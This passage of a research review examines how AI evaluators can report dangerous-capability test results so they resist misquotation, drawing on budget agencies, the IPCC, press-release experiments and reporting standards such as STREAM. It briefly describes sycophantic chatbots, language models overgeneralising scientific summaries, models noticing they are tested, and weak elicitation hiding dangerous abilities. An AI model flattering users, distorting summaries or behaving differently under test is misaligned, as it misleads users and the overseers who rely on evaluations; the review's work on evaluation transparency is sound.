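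So the rule against recommendations did not prevent the attack, since an inconvenient number was enough to provoke it. Another rule gave CBO better protection. The White House objected that CBO had assumed the 2017 tax cuts would expire, and wanted it to compare the bill with the tax rates people were already paying. This is a reasonable argument about the criteria. But CBO generally has to assume that current law will continue, under rules that Congress wrote into law or CBO developed with the budget committees. Critics could call the assumption bad, but it was hard to claim that CBO had picked it to hurt this bill. An AI developer that sets its own danger threshold lacks this protection against the charge that it picked the threshold to suit its result.

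CBO compares its projections with actual results every year. CBO (2026) found that its June 2024 projections for fiscal year 2025 were too low by $334 billion (6%) for revenue and $121 billion (2%) for spending. It printed these figures next to its average past errors of 6% for revenue and 3% for spending.

Part of the revenue error came from tariffs that Trump raised after the projection. Customs duties brought in $195 billion, $119 billion more than CBO had expected. CBO does not try to predict such decisions, but it still included the duties when it calculated the error, as it usually does. It also showed the result without them, which was a shortfall of $216 billion, or 4%.

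Within weeks, Thompson (2026), a former Treasury official, cited the review as a reminder that CBO's forecasts are "almost always wrong". That is also true of nearly any forecast that gives a single number. He gave the revenue error as $331 billion and did not mention tariffs, which account for more than a third of it. In April, The Washington Stand's *CBO Spending, Growth Projections Often Wrong on Big Bills, Analysis Finds* (2026) quoted a watchdog group that conceded the routine forecasts were generally accurate, then used CBO's "self-audits" as evidence against it on major bills.

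Thompson made a better point when he wrote that CBO had underestimated corporate tax receipts in five of the last six years. The average error that CBO prints ignores direction, so an agency that was 9% too low every year would look the same as one that alternated between 9% too low and 9% too high. Anyone who suspects CBO of leaning one way needs to see the direction of each year's error. CBO publishes the data and code behind its reviews, so critics can work this out and CBO's defenders can check their results.

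The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) was slower to publish the models themselves. *A Good Start*, in the newsletter libertylensecon, had complained that CBO posted only six models in five years. By April 2026, CBO listed 25 collections of code and data, including code for ten models released that year (CBO 2026). The newsletter welcomed this, as the title suggests, though it had asked for enough code and data to test the assumptions behind trillion-dollar estimates.

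An AI evaluator could adopt the yearly review almost unchanged. If it predicted in January that a model would give criminals little help, then the following January it could list the known cases in which criminals had used the model and say whether its prediction had been right.

### British rules on checking, early access and misuse

In October 2012 the British government cancelled its award of the West Coast rail franchise. Officials had miscalculated how much financial security the bidders should provide. Virgin, the losing bidder, was already challenging the decision in court. The Treasury reviewed the quality of models across government and in 2015 published the Aqua Book, its guidance on analysis.

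The Aqua Book separates the person who commissions an analysis from the analyst who carries it out and the assurer who checks it. It calls for work that others could repeat, with the uncertainty stated, and for checks in proportion to what depends on the result. These checks help a department find errors before its opponents do. In an AI evaluation, the assurer might re-mark a sample of the model's answers without knowing the score the team reported.

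British statisticians also worry about what ministers do with figures before the public sees them. A minister who gets bad unemployment figures early can prepare an excuse or announce better news the same morning. A 2008 order generally limits this early access to 24 hours, and the Office for National Statistics ended it for its own statistics in 2017.

This rule is compatible with the Yellow Book's, even though the Yellow Book gives officials the whole draft. An audited agency may know that the auditors have misread a file, whereas a minister has nothing to correct in an unemployment figure and can only prepare a reaction to it. An AI evaluator could follow both rules by sending a draft to the developer's engineers for factual comments and asking them to keep it from the press office.

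The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, also corrects politicians in public. In September 2017 Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, wrote in the *Daily Telegraph* that Britain would take back control of roughly £350 million a week after leaving the European Union, and that much of it could go to the health service. The figure was notorious from the referendum campaign, when the authority's previous chair had called it misleading.

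Sir David Norgrove, the authority's chair, replied in a public letter on 17 September. He wrote that Johnson had confused gross and net contributions, and had assumed that the government would not replace the money that British farmers and scientists received from the EU. Norgrove called this "a clear misuse of official statistics". The same day, Johnson accused Norgrove of distorting his article, complained that he had not raised the matter privately, and asked him to withdraw the letter. Norgrove did not. The following January Johnson told the *Guardian* that the £350 million had been an underestimate.

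The letter did not change Johnson's mind, and the authority had no power to punish him. But it gave journalists and opponents a short correction from a body with a legal duty to protect official statistics, and it was specific enough for Johnson's supporters to dispute. An AI evaluator whose results a company has misused could write the same kind of letter, stating the company's claim, the error in it and what the test found. The evaluator would have to correct campaigners who exaggerate a danger just as readily, or people would see its letters as advocacy.

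### Calibrated words and approval by governments

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews published research for governments, many of which have strong economic reasons to dislike the results. Its 2010 guidance, still used for its sixth assessment, gives authors two scales.

On the likelihood scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Authors use the scale only when they can estimate a probability. They also rate their confidence in a statement, from very low to very high, based on the quality and agreement of the evidence. If several studies are consistent, they can express high confidence without giving a probability.

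The scales are meant to make authors use words such as "likely" consistently, although experiments have found that many readers still understand the words differently from the IPCC. Authors must also provide a traceable account, which explains in the underlying chapter how they got from the evidence to the rating, and the summary refers readers to the relevant sections. When the sixth assessment says that humans are very likely the main driver of the worldwide retreat of glaciers since the 1990s, a sceptic can follow the reference and challenge the evidence behind that rating.

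Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, in a meeting that usually lasts several days. The scientists who wrote the chapters attend, and any change must be consistent with those chapters.

The case for approval is that a government can't easily dismiss the summary as the work of activists after agreeing to every sentence. Delegates also notice unclear wording that specialists miss. Their countries have opposing interests, so if an oil exporter tries to soften a sentence, a low-lying island state will probably object.

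Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, criticized the government approval of the climate panel's summary in an open letter in April 2014. He wrote that delegates had removed any text that made even one government uncomfortable, deleting almost three-quarters of the section on his subject. He suggested calling the result a "Summary *by* Policymakers" instead of a "Summary for Policymakers".

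Stavins shows that the safeguard lets scientists refuse a sentence that contradicts their chapter, but doesn't let them make delegates keep a true one. The material the delegates deleted stayed in the full chapter, which far fewer people read. I expect approval to work worse for AI reports, because if one developer approved an evaluator's summary, it could delete whatever made it uncomfortable with no rival present to object.

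### The glacier error as a test

The IPCC's 2007 assessment stated that the glaciers of the Himalayas could disappear by 2035 and described the likelihood as "very high". There was no good evidence for the date. The assessment took it from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. Reviewers had questioned the passage before publication, but the IPCC did not address their comments properly.

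In late 2009 an Indian government paper disputed the claim that the glaciers were melting so fast, and the IPCC's chairman dismissed the paper as "voodoo science". In January 2010 the panel admitted that the estimate was poorly substantiated and that it had not properly applied its standards of evidence. By then opponents were using one paragraph in a report of nearly 3,000 pages to cast doubt on the rest.

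Most of the protections failed. The confident wording made a baseless claim look stronger, and line-by-line approval did not help because the sentence was in a regional chapter, not the summary. The reference to WWF did let outsiders trace the date to its source, but only years after publication.

The United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. In August 2010 the council reported that the assessment process had been successful overall, but it criticised the slow response to the error. It also found that some authors had expressed high confidence in vague statements with little evidence behind them. It recommended stronger powers for the editors who check that authors answer reviewers, and clearer rules on sources outside scientific journals. The IPCC had no procedure for handling alleged errors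 in 2009, so its chairman had to improvise. In 2011 it adopted one that covers who investigates an alleged error and how the panel publishes a correction.

### Which rules need a law

An evaluator needs no permission to put limitations next to findings, print the developer's objections with its own answers, define its probability words or mark where it left something out. It can also correct misquotations in public, review its old predictions and decide in advance how it will withdraw a faulty report. Following these rules takes staff time and causes some embarrassment.

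GAO, however, has a legal right to federal agencies' records, while an AI evaluator sees only what the developer agrees to show it. The evaluator also can't limit how early a company's executives see the company's own test results, or have a legislature set the criteria so that nobody suspects the evaluator of choosing them. Line-by-line approval requires governments with opposing interests that are willing to attend.

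The right to publish over a developer's objections falls in between. An evaluator can write it into the contract before testing begins, along with a deadline for comments and a term that lets the developer reply to the report but not delete anything from it. But a developer that dislikes those terms can hire an evaluator that doesn't require them. A law requiring every evaluator to use the same terms would prevent this.

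## What studies of readers, press releases and citations have measured

Audit offices and the climate panel learned many of their rules from experience. Psychologists and medical researchers have tested some of the assumptions behind such rules, such as the assumption that readers distrust a number printed with a range, or that journalists cut every caveat. Most of the experiments concern medicine or official statistics, and the participants had nothing to gain by misquoting anyone, so the experiments are more informative about careless readers of an AI evaluation than about hostile ones.

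### Exaggeration usually starts before the journalist

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) checked whether journalists are to blame for exaggerated news, as scientists often claim. They collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the journal articles behind them and the 668 news stories that followed. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article. For example, an article might report that wine drinkers had more cancer, while the press release said that wine "increases" the risk.

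| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after an exaggerated press release | News that exaggerated after a press release without exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A cause claimed from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| A conclusion about people from animal or laboratory research | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Sumner and colleagues also give the last row as an odds ratio of 56. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds are about 6 to 1 for 86% and 1 to 9 for 10%, and dividing the first by the second gives roughly 56. A journalist who wrote "56 times as likely" would be wrong, because 86% is only about nine times 10%, so authors who expect to be misquoted should print the percentages.

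The study was observational, so a tempting subject might have led press officers and journalists to exaggerate independently. In that case, more careful press releases would change little. The pattern mostly held up in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019), which repeated the work with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. For causal claims, 82% of news stories were exaggerated when the press release was, and 16% when it was not. The link disappeared for advice, possibly because exaggeration was poorly defined. The definition included, for example, a press officer's sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate.

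The exaggeration often starts earlier, in the scientists' own abstracts. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* traced 41 medical trials from the abstract to the news. Seventeen abstracts contained spin, and in 16 of those cases the press release and the news repeated it. Only three of the 24 abstracts without spin led to press releases with spin. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found spin in 57% of the abstracts for 93 heart trials whose main result was not statistically significant.

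In AI, a system card's summary is like a paper's abstract, and the launch announcement is like a press release. The developer writes both. If the summary claims that a model "gives attackers no meaningful help" when testers only ran the model alone, the news will probably repeat the claim. But careful wording may restrain AI reporters less than it restrains health reporters, because AI reporters can also draw on leaks, lawsuits and rival experts.

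### A trial of more careful press releases

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tested whether better press releases lead to better news. Nine British press offices sent in 312 draft releases, which the researchers randomly divided into four groups. For one group, they suggested a headline and main claim that matched the evidence, such as "may increase" for a correlation. For another, they suggested an explicit caveat, such as that an observational study can't show that wine caused cancer. A third group received both suggestions, and the control group received only a synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could reject any suggestion. The researchers then examined 2,257 news items.

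Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of the news stories from the two groups with suggested claims and in 52% of the rest. The difference was statistically significant but small, and it came from the group that received both suggestions, where 62% of headlines matched. The suggestions did not significantly affect the main claims in the stories.

The result was weak partly because press officers rejected many suggestions and many were already writing cautiously, so journalists saw similar press releases from every group. When Adams and colleagues instead sorted the press releases by their final wording, 60% of news headlines matched the evidence if the press release headline did, compared with 32% if it did not. This comparison is not randomized, and the difference may arise because careful press offices deal with careful journalists. The true effect of wording could be anywhere from modest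 to large.

Caveats reached the news less often than cautious claims did. When a press release contained a caveat, 20% of news stories did too, compared with under 1% when it didn't. An AI evaluator should therefore put the most important limit inside the claim. A journalist can easily drop the second sentence of "The model solved 83 exercises. The practice networks had no defenders." It takes more effort to remove the limit from "The model solved 83 of 100 exercises on undefended practice networks."

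Press officers may fear that caution will reduce coverage, and the evidence on this is mixed. In the trial, 55% of press releases made the news, whether or not they came from the groups with suggested claims. Sumner and colleagues had also found no clear advantage in coverage for exaggerated releases. But Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study of 129 press releases in which exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to attract news coverage. The disagreement matters more for a small evaluator that needs attention than for a leading AI developer, whose launches will make the news anyway.

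Press officers can also change their habits. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) found fewer overstated causal claims after the 2014 study was published, though other things may have changed in the same period.

Instead of reading a long system card's summary or the news coverage, a reader may ask a chatbot to summarise the card. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. Even when the prompt asked for accuracy, most of the models broadened the conclusions, three of them in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of an overbroad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Newer models have since replaced those ten and may do better.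 An evaluator can easily check by asking several current chatbots to summarise a draft and noting which limits they leave out.

### How citation turns a guess into a fact

Specialists can distort a finding without any help from the press. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg mapped 242 papers on the belief that beta-amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, damages the muscles of people with a rare muscle disease. He found three ways in which researchers had made the belief look better established than it was. They neglected papers that contradicted it, published many papers that repeated it without new data (which he called amplification), and turned a hypothesis into a fact by citing it as one (which he called invention).

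In a hypothetical AI case, a tester writes that a model "might help a novice with one step of making a toxin". A think tank cites this as evidence that models "can help novices make toxins". Ten newsletters cite the think tank, and a legislator refers to a dozen sources, although only one of them ran a test. The IPCC's false date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers spread in a similar way.

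*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, by other researchers, describes the same pattern in research on removing bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. In a network of 72 studies, an article that questioned whether the operation works received two citations, while believers in the operation cited one another heavily.

Uneven citation does not prove bias, since a rarely cited paper may be weak and a frequently cited one may have come first. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* reports that the most cited article was the one generally credited with starting research on pools and childhood asthma. But five of the six most cited researchers worked in the same group, which a reader who only counted sources would not notice.

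Anyone can check a doubtful claim by following its citations backwards. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* did this for well-known figures about irrigation's share of food and water, in networks of 764 and 2,926 documents. It looked for trails ending in a document that gave no source or did not contain the claim. An AI evaluator can shorten such trails by giving each main result a permanent number and a sentence on what the result does not cover, so later writers have something exact to cite.

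People often misquote even without a motive. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 studies that compared citations with their sources. About 25% of the citations contained an error, and 12% contained a major one. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies covering 32,000 quotations and found errors in about 17%. At those rates, between 8 and 13 of every 50 articles citing an AI evaluation would get it wrong in some way. An evaluator who finds a misquotation should consider carelessness before accusing anyone of malice.

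### Spin, ranges and probability words

Isabelle Boutron and colleagues tested how spin affects expert readers. They took abstracts with spin from cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant, rewrote them without the spin, and randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one version or the other. Clinicians who read the versions with spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10, according to *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, a review of such studies. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the effect could be trivial or fairly substantial. The same readers judged the trial less rigorous, which suggests that they noticed something was wrong and were influenced anyway.

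Laypeople seem easier to sway than cancer doctors. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) gave patients and carers news stories with and without spin, and the spin raised the benefit they expected from the treatment by about two points out of ten. Few legislators or investors can judge a hacking test as well as a cancer doctor can judge a cancer trial, so the result for laypeople is probably the better guide to how they would read an AI report.

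Many authors worry that readers will distrust them if they are honest about uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In one of the texts, an official report put British unemployment at 1,484,000. Some participants saw only that figure, others also saw a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000"), and a third group read instead that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

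Across the four experiments, the vague sentence reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), while the range reduced it by only 0.15. If one reader saw the bare figure and another saw the range, the first would trust the number more in about 54 of 100 such pairs, where 50 would mean no difference. If the second reader saw the vague sentence instead, it would be about 65. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced the number, but the vague sentence slightly reduced that trust.

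The same team ran an experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers of a real article. Some saw that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". These readers noticed the uncertainty but did not trust the figure or the statisticians any less. In the earlier experiments, readers did not notice the word "estimated" on its own. People who disliked immigration trusted migration figures less than others did, but adding a range did not lower their trust further.

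*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a later test of 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants were told that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a vague sentence about the uncertainty lowered it by 0.26.

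Findings differ on how stating uncertainty affects trust. Kerr and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* reports parallel trials in Norway and the United States. A margin of error combined with plain language made information seem less trustworthy to Norwegians, but the drop among Americans was smaller and not significant. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a 2025 review, notes that people may receive narrow ranges better than wide ones.

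An AI evaluator can still conclude that writing "83%, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%" will do little to reduce readers' trust, and that writing "these results are subject to uncertainty" may reduce it more while telling them less. But those experiments tested uncertainty about a number, not doubts such as whether practice networks resemble real ones. The paper on the Norwegian and American trials cites an earlier experiment in which a note that the evidence was low quality did reduce trust. That is not a good reason to omit such a note, because readers ought to trust weak evidence less.

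Readers often take probability words to mean something less extreme than the writer intended. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) showed volunteers sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and asked what probability each one conveyed. The answers tended to be closer to 50% than the panel intended. Many readers took "very likely", which the panel defines as more than 90%, to mean well under 90%, even with the official definitions available. Printing the numerical range beside the word in each sentence brought answers closer to the intended meaning, and Budescu's team later found the same in a study of 24 countries. A developer that writes that serious misuse is "very unlikely" should therefore add the figure it has in mind, such as "less than 10%". If it has no figure in mind, it should describe the evidence instead of using a word that sounds like a measurement.

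### What an accusation does to a finding

*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) compared attacks on evidence with attacks on people. First 439 American students, and then 199 adults from across the country, read unfamiliar scientific claims, such as that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Half of the claims under study came with a sentence of criticism. Participants rated their attitude to each claim on a six-point scale, and the table shows how far each criticism moved the average against the claim.

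| Criticism | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist made up data in this study | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist made up data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial interest in the result | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Colleagues think the scientist is sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

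The effects of the first four criticisms did not differ reliably, and the last two had no reliable effect. A paid consultancy therefore did about as much harm as a flawed experiment. Readers seemed to care whether the scientist was honest and independent, and to disregard gossip about competence.

An opponent who reads only the funding statement can therefore do serious damage to an evaluator who takes a developer's money. The experiment somewhat exaggerates the danger, because participants knew nothing else about the subject and nobody answered the accusation. A regulator who has followed an evaluator's work for years has more evidence to judge by. Results also differ between studies. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (2025) had readers judge disputes in which the person disagreeing sometimes had a conflict of interest, and found that readers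 were fairly insensitive to the conflict. Evaluators therefore can't count on the public to discount a critic who has a stake in the outcome.

### Admitting a weakness before an opponent finds it

An evaluator who discloses funding before anyone raises it may still lose readers' trust. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues, 2012) gave 269 American physicians abstracts about invented drugs, varying the rigour of the trial and the funding statement. The physicians recognised better methods. But according to the NEJM summary, when a drug company had funded the trial, they thought it less rigorous, had less confidence in it and were less willing to prescribe the drug. They were about half as willing to prescribe after an industry-funded trial as after one funded by the National Institutes of Health, and this held even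 for the most rigorous trials.

European doctors reacted less to funding disclosures. A French trial, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, randomly assigned 354 general practitioners to read real abstracts that gave no funding information, named the funder, or named the funder and disclosed the researchers' own conflicts of interest. It found no evidence of a large effect on the doctors' confidence in the conclusions, though it was too small to detect a slight one. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists read about a fictional antipsychotic drug. The funding statement made no difference to their judgement, but they were more critical when the drug appeared to work.

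So a plain funding statement may reduce readers' confidence a lot or hardly at all. It can also mislead them, since the American physicians penalised good trials along with bad ones. An evaluator with mixed funding should accompany the statement with facts that help readers judge how much the funding matters, such as who chose the tests and who could delete text. None of these trials tested that combination, but it gives a fair reader something to consider besides the money.

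Researchers have studied admissions of weakness more generally as "two-sided messages", which include arguments against their own conclusion. Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis found that messages were slightly more persuasive when they raised an objection and answered it than when they left objections out. They were slightly less persuasive when they raised an objection without answering it.

An honest evaluator can't answer every objection. If testers don't know how the model would perform against a defended network, they have to leave that doubt unresolved and accept that it weakens the report. But they can state its consequence, for example "We therefore draw no conclusion about banks." This keeps an opponent from presenting the objection as a discovery, even though it remains unanswered.

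"Stealing thunder" means revealing one's own bad news before somebody else does. Lawyers do it in court, and psychologists have tested it on mock juries. In experiments on public relations, such as one by Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005), people found an organisation more credible if it disclosed a crisis itself than if they learned of it from others.

That comparison leaves out the case in which nobody ever finds out. Suppose a developer loses 2 points of credibility by admitting a problem and 5 if an opponent exposes it. Judged by reputation alone, silence is worse only if the chance of exposure is above 2/5, or 40%. For AI developers the chance may well be higher, because former employees talk and lawsuits can open company files. The calculation also leaves out harm to people who relied on the report, which for a safety report is a better reason to disclose than reputation.

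Admitting a weakness may also hurt credibility less than authors expect. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* describes evidence that admitting uncertainty can make a source seem more honest but, to some people, less competent. If Barnes and colleagues are right that readers punish dishonesty far more than incompetence, the gain in perceived honesty outweighs the loss in perceived competence. *Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty* also cites research in which people mistrusted claims of absolute safety more than admissions of uncertainty.

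### Warnings, short cards and first impressions of AI

Recent experiments on AI suggest that general warnings have little effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. A label that only identified it as AI made no difference. Explicit warnings about flattery or its effects lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but did not reduce the chatbot's influence. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) likewise found that readers rated AI advice highly, an average of 3.94 out of 5, whichever disclaimer came with it. A sentence such as "benchmarks have limitations" at the front of a system card will probably have no more effect.

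In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 people read news articles with no statement about the use of AI, a one-line statement or a detailed one. Only the detailed statement lowered trust. Both kinds of statement led people to check sources more often, and the detailed one had the larger effect. About two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed statement. An evaluator should welcome readers who check sources, even if they are less trusting. The study was small, so its findings need to be replicated.

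Many of those who preferred one line also wanted the option to open more detail. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) supports offering both. Its 235 participants, who included developers, compliance experts and members of the public, decided whether to recommend or reject an AI system. Those given a short card of risks and benefits finished faster than those given a full report, and their answers were better on average. Some found the card too simple for complex decisions, so it works better as an introduction to the report than as a substitute for it.

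People who are new to the subject also change their views the most. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about a book that predicts human extinction from AI. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the topic beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered it. The attendees had chosen to come and there was no comparison group, so the figures don't apply to the general public. But whoever first explains a test result to a newcomer, whether the evaluator or an opponent, may have an outsized influence.

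### Where an author's effort should go

Most of these experiments measured trust or attitudes soon after people had read something, and changes in these may not affect what people do. *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science* combined experiments with 3,761 people. The experiments raised trust in science but did not make participants more willing to wear masks, keep their distance or get vaccinated. Reporting a range that lowers trust by 0.15 standard deviations is therefore unlikely to change a regulator's decision, and evaluators have no good excuse for leaving it out.

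The wording of the main claim deserves the most work, in the summary and in the announcement. In the press release trial, news headlines were 28 percentage points more likely to match the evidence when the press release headline did. Even if careful press offices account for most of that gap, no other choice in these studies offers as much benefit for an hour's editing. Independence from the developer may matter as much, but editing can't create it, and the trials found different results on how much a plain funding statement harms a report.

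None of these experiments gave an evaluation report to people with a reason to misuse it. A researcher could do so cheaply by writing two versions of the same AI test summary and giving them at random to campaigners and company press officers. Each participant would be asked for the most useful quotation they could find, and independent readers would then count how many quotations misrepresented the full report.

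## What AI evaluation reports disclose and how developers respond

An evaluator can follow all the advice on wording and still publish a result that nobody can check. Suppose a system card reports that a model scored 59% on a virology test. To judge that number, a reader needs to know what the questions were like, how hard the testers tried to get good answers from the model, and how well virologists do on the same test. Researchers, government institutes and the AI industry have listed what a report should disclose, and a few groups have graded published reports against such lists.

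### The 28 criteria of STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed list, with 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. STREAM stands for "Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Its first version covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. It does not fully cover uplift studies, in which people attempt a task with and without a model's help.

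Three of the authors separately expanded an earlier checklist and then merged their drafts. They revised the result after comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people used a near-final version to grade two recent reports, and the authors clarified the wording where the graders had trouble.

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what the developer must report |
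|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test relates to, and a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, and who or what marked the answers |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The version tested, the safeguards that were on, and the prompts and tools |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, with their uncertainty |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did, or why there is no such comparison |
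| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, the results that would have changed it, and any disagreement among staff |

Some of the criteria are alternatives. For example, a developer who used a second model to mark the answers doesn't have to describe human markers.

Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a full version, worth one point. To meet the minimum on uncertainty, a developer must report a confidence interval or a similar measure with the score, and for full credit it must also state how many times it ran the test. On elicitation, a list of methods meets the minimum, while full credit requires details such as how the testers designed their prompts and how much computing time they allowed. McCaslin and colleagues think outsiders can't properly scrutinise a report that falls short of full marks, but they award half points to recognise developers who make an honest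 start.

Information in other documents doesn't count. Even if a benchmark's original paper reports human experts' scores, the developer has to repeat them in its own report, because many readers will never look up that paper.

Several criteria make a score harder to misuse by requiring the developer to state what a high or low score would show, and whether it decided this before or after the test. In the paper's invented example, a model takes a multiple-choice test on fixing problems in laboratory experiments. Science graduates without special training score 60% on it. The developer treats a score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill, since the test is easier than real laboratory work. A score above 60% would only be a reason to test further. If the model scored 65%, a campaigner could not fairly quote that as proof of danger, nor could the developer quote it as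 proof of safety.

The developer must also report results under other test conditions, or state that it has none. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented model that averages 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with extra software to guide its work, and 63.7% when testers also allow more computing time and keep the best of five attempts. Human experts average 62% in the same set of examples. A developer who published only the 47.3% could truthfully write that its model scored below the experts.

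The paper includes a three-page template with sentences to complete, such as "This interpretation was / was not registered prior to obtaining evaluation results." A developer who uses the template has to say whether the interpretation was registered beforehand.

Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as a method for getting around a model's safeguards. A developer can leave them out without losing points if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and includes a statement from that body in the report. The value of this practice, called attestation, depends on what the body is willing to state. Readers learn much more from "We tried for two weeks to improve on these prompts and could not" than from "We have seen the prompts."

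### The evaluators and the shelf life of a result

STREAM contains little about who the evaluators are and what they were allowed to do. Staufer and colleagues cover this with "audit cards", which can be separate documents or part of a system card. An audit card gives six kinds of context: who the evaluators are, what they tested, how they tested it, their access and resources, the integrity of the process (including who selected and paid them), and who reviewed the work. Evaluators should also justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit limitations. For GPT-5.5, AISI's inability to test the final safeguards would appear under access.

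Under the second heading, evaluators should also state when a result stops being valid, for instance after the developer retrains the model or connects it to new tools. Anyone can then point to that condition if a company keeps quoting a favourable result after changing the product, or if a critic keeps quoting a weakness that no longer exists.

### What evaluators may keep secret

Disclosure can help criminals as well as critics, so ISED distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough to understand a result, trusted bodies such as governments can receive more sensitive material, and the developer may need every detail of a weakness to fix it. If a set of questions is too dangerous to publish, the evaluator can describe how experts wrote and checked it and include a made-up, harmless example.

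Another reason to keep questions private is that published ones can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. ISED suggests holding back a large share of the questions as a control. If a model scored 90% on the published questions and 60% on equally hard secret ones, readers would have good reason to distrust the 90%.

Institutes from nine countries and the European Union have written joint guidance for outside evaluators. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends that evaluators develop their prompts on one part of a question set, typically 70% to 80%, and calculate the published score on questions they have not looked at. Otherwise they may choose prompts that suit only the questions they developed them on. It also recommends that they record the settings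 they tried and rejected, and report any sign that the model noticed the test. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results.

The Frontier Model Forum is an association of leading AI developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information about biological tests into three tiers:

- The public can see the research question, the general method, sample tasks, the main findings and the limitations.
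- Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, can also see detailed threat scenarios, detailed interpretation of the results and most details of elicitation.
- Only those responsible for controlling the risk can see specific weaknesses in a model, its training data and private question sets.

The forum differs most clearly from McCaslin and colleagues on elicitation. Many of the experts the forum consulted wanted elicitation details made public, but they did not all agree, so the forum suggests publishing only general information such as the hours spent. STREAM gives full credit only for much more detail, unless an outsider attests to what is missing. Elicitation matters most when a developer claims that a model is not dangerous, because a tester who makes little effort can get a low score even from a dangerous model.

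Some experts told the forum that developers should disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. This makes sense, since prompts that failed to extract anything harmful are of little use to a criminal, although they might work on a later model. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, the forum accepts that researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. Attestation is especially useful in that case, because readers get the least evidence for the most alarming conclusions, and an opponent can dismiss those conclusions as exaggeration.

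A minimum public statement would also help. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes giving the full findings to the company and an oversight body, and giving the public a statement with required sections on the evaluation's scope, overall result and limitations.

### How published reports compare with the standards

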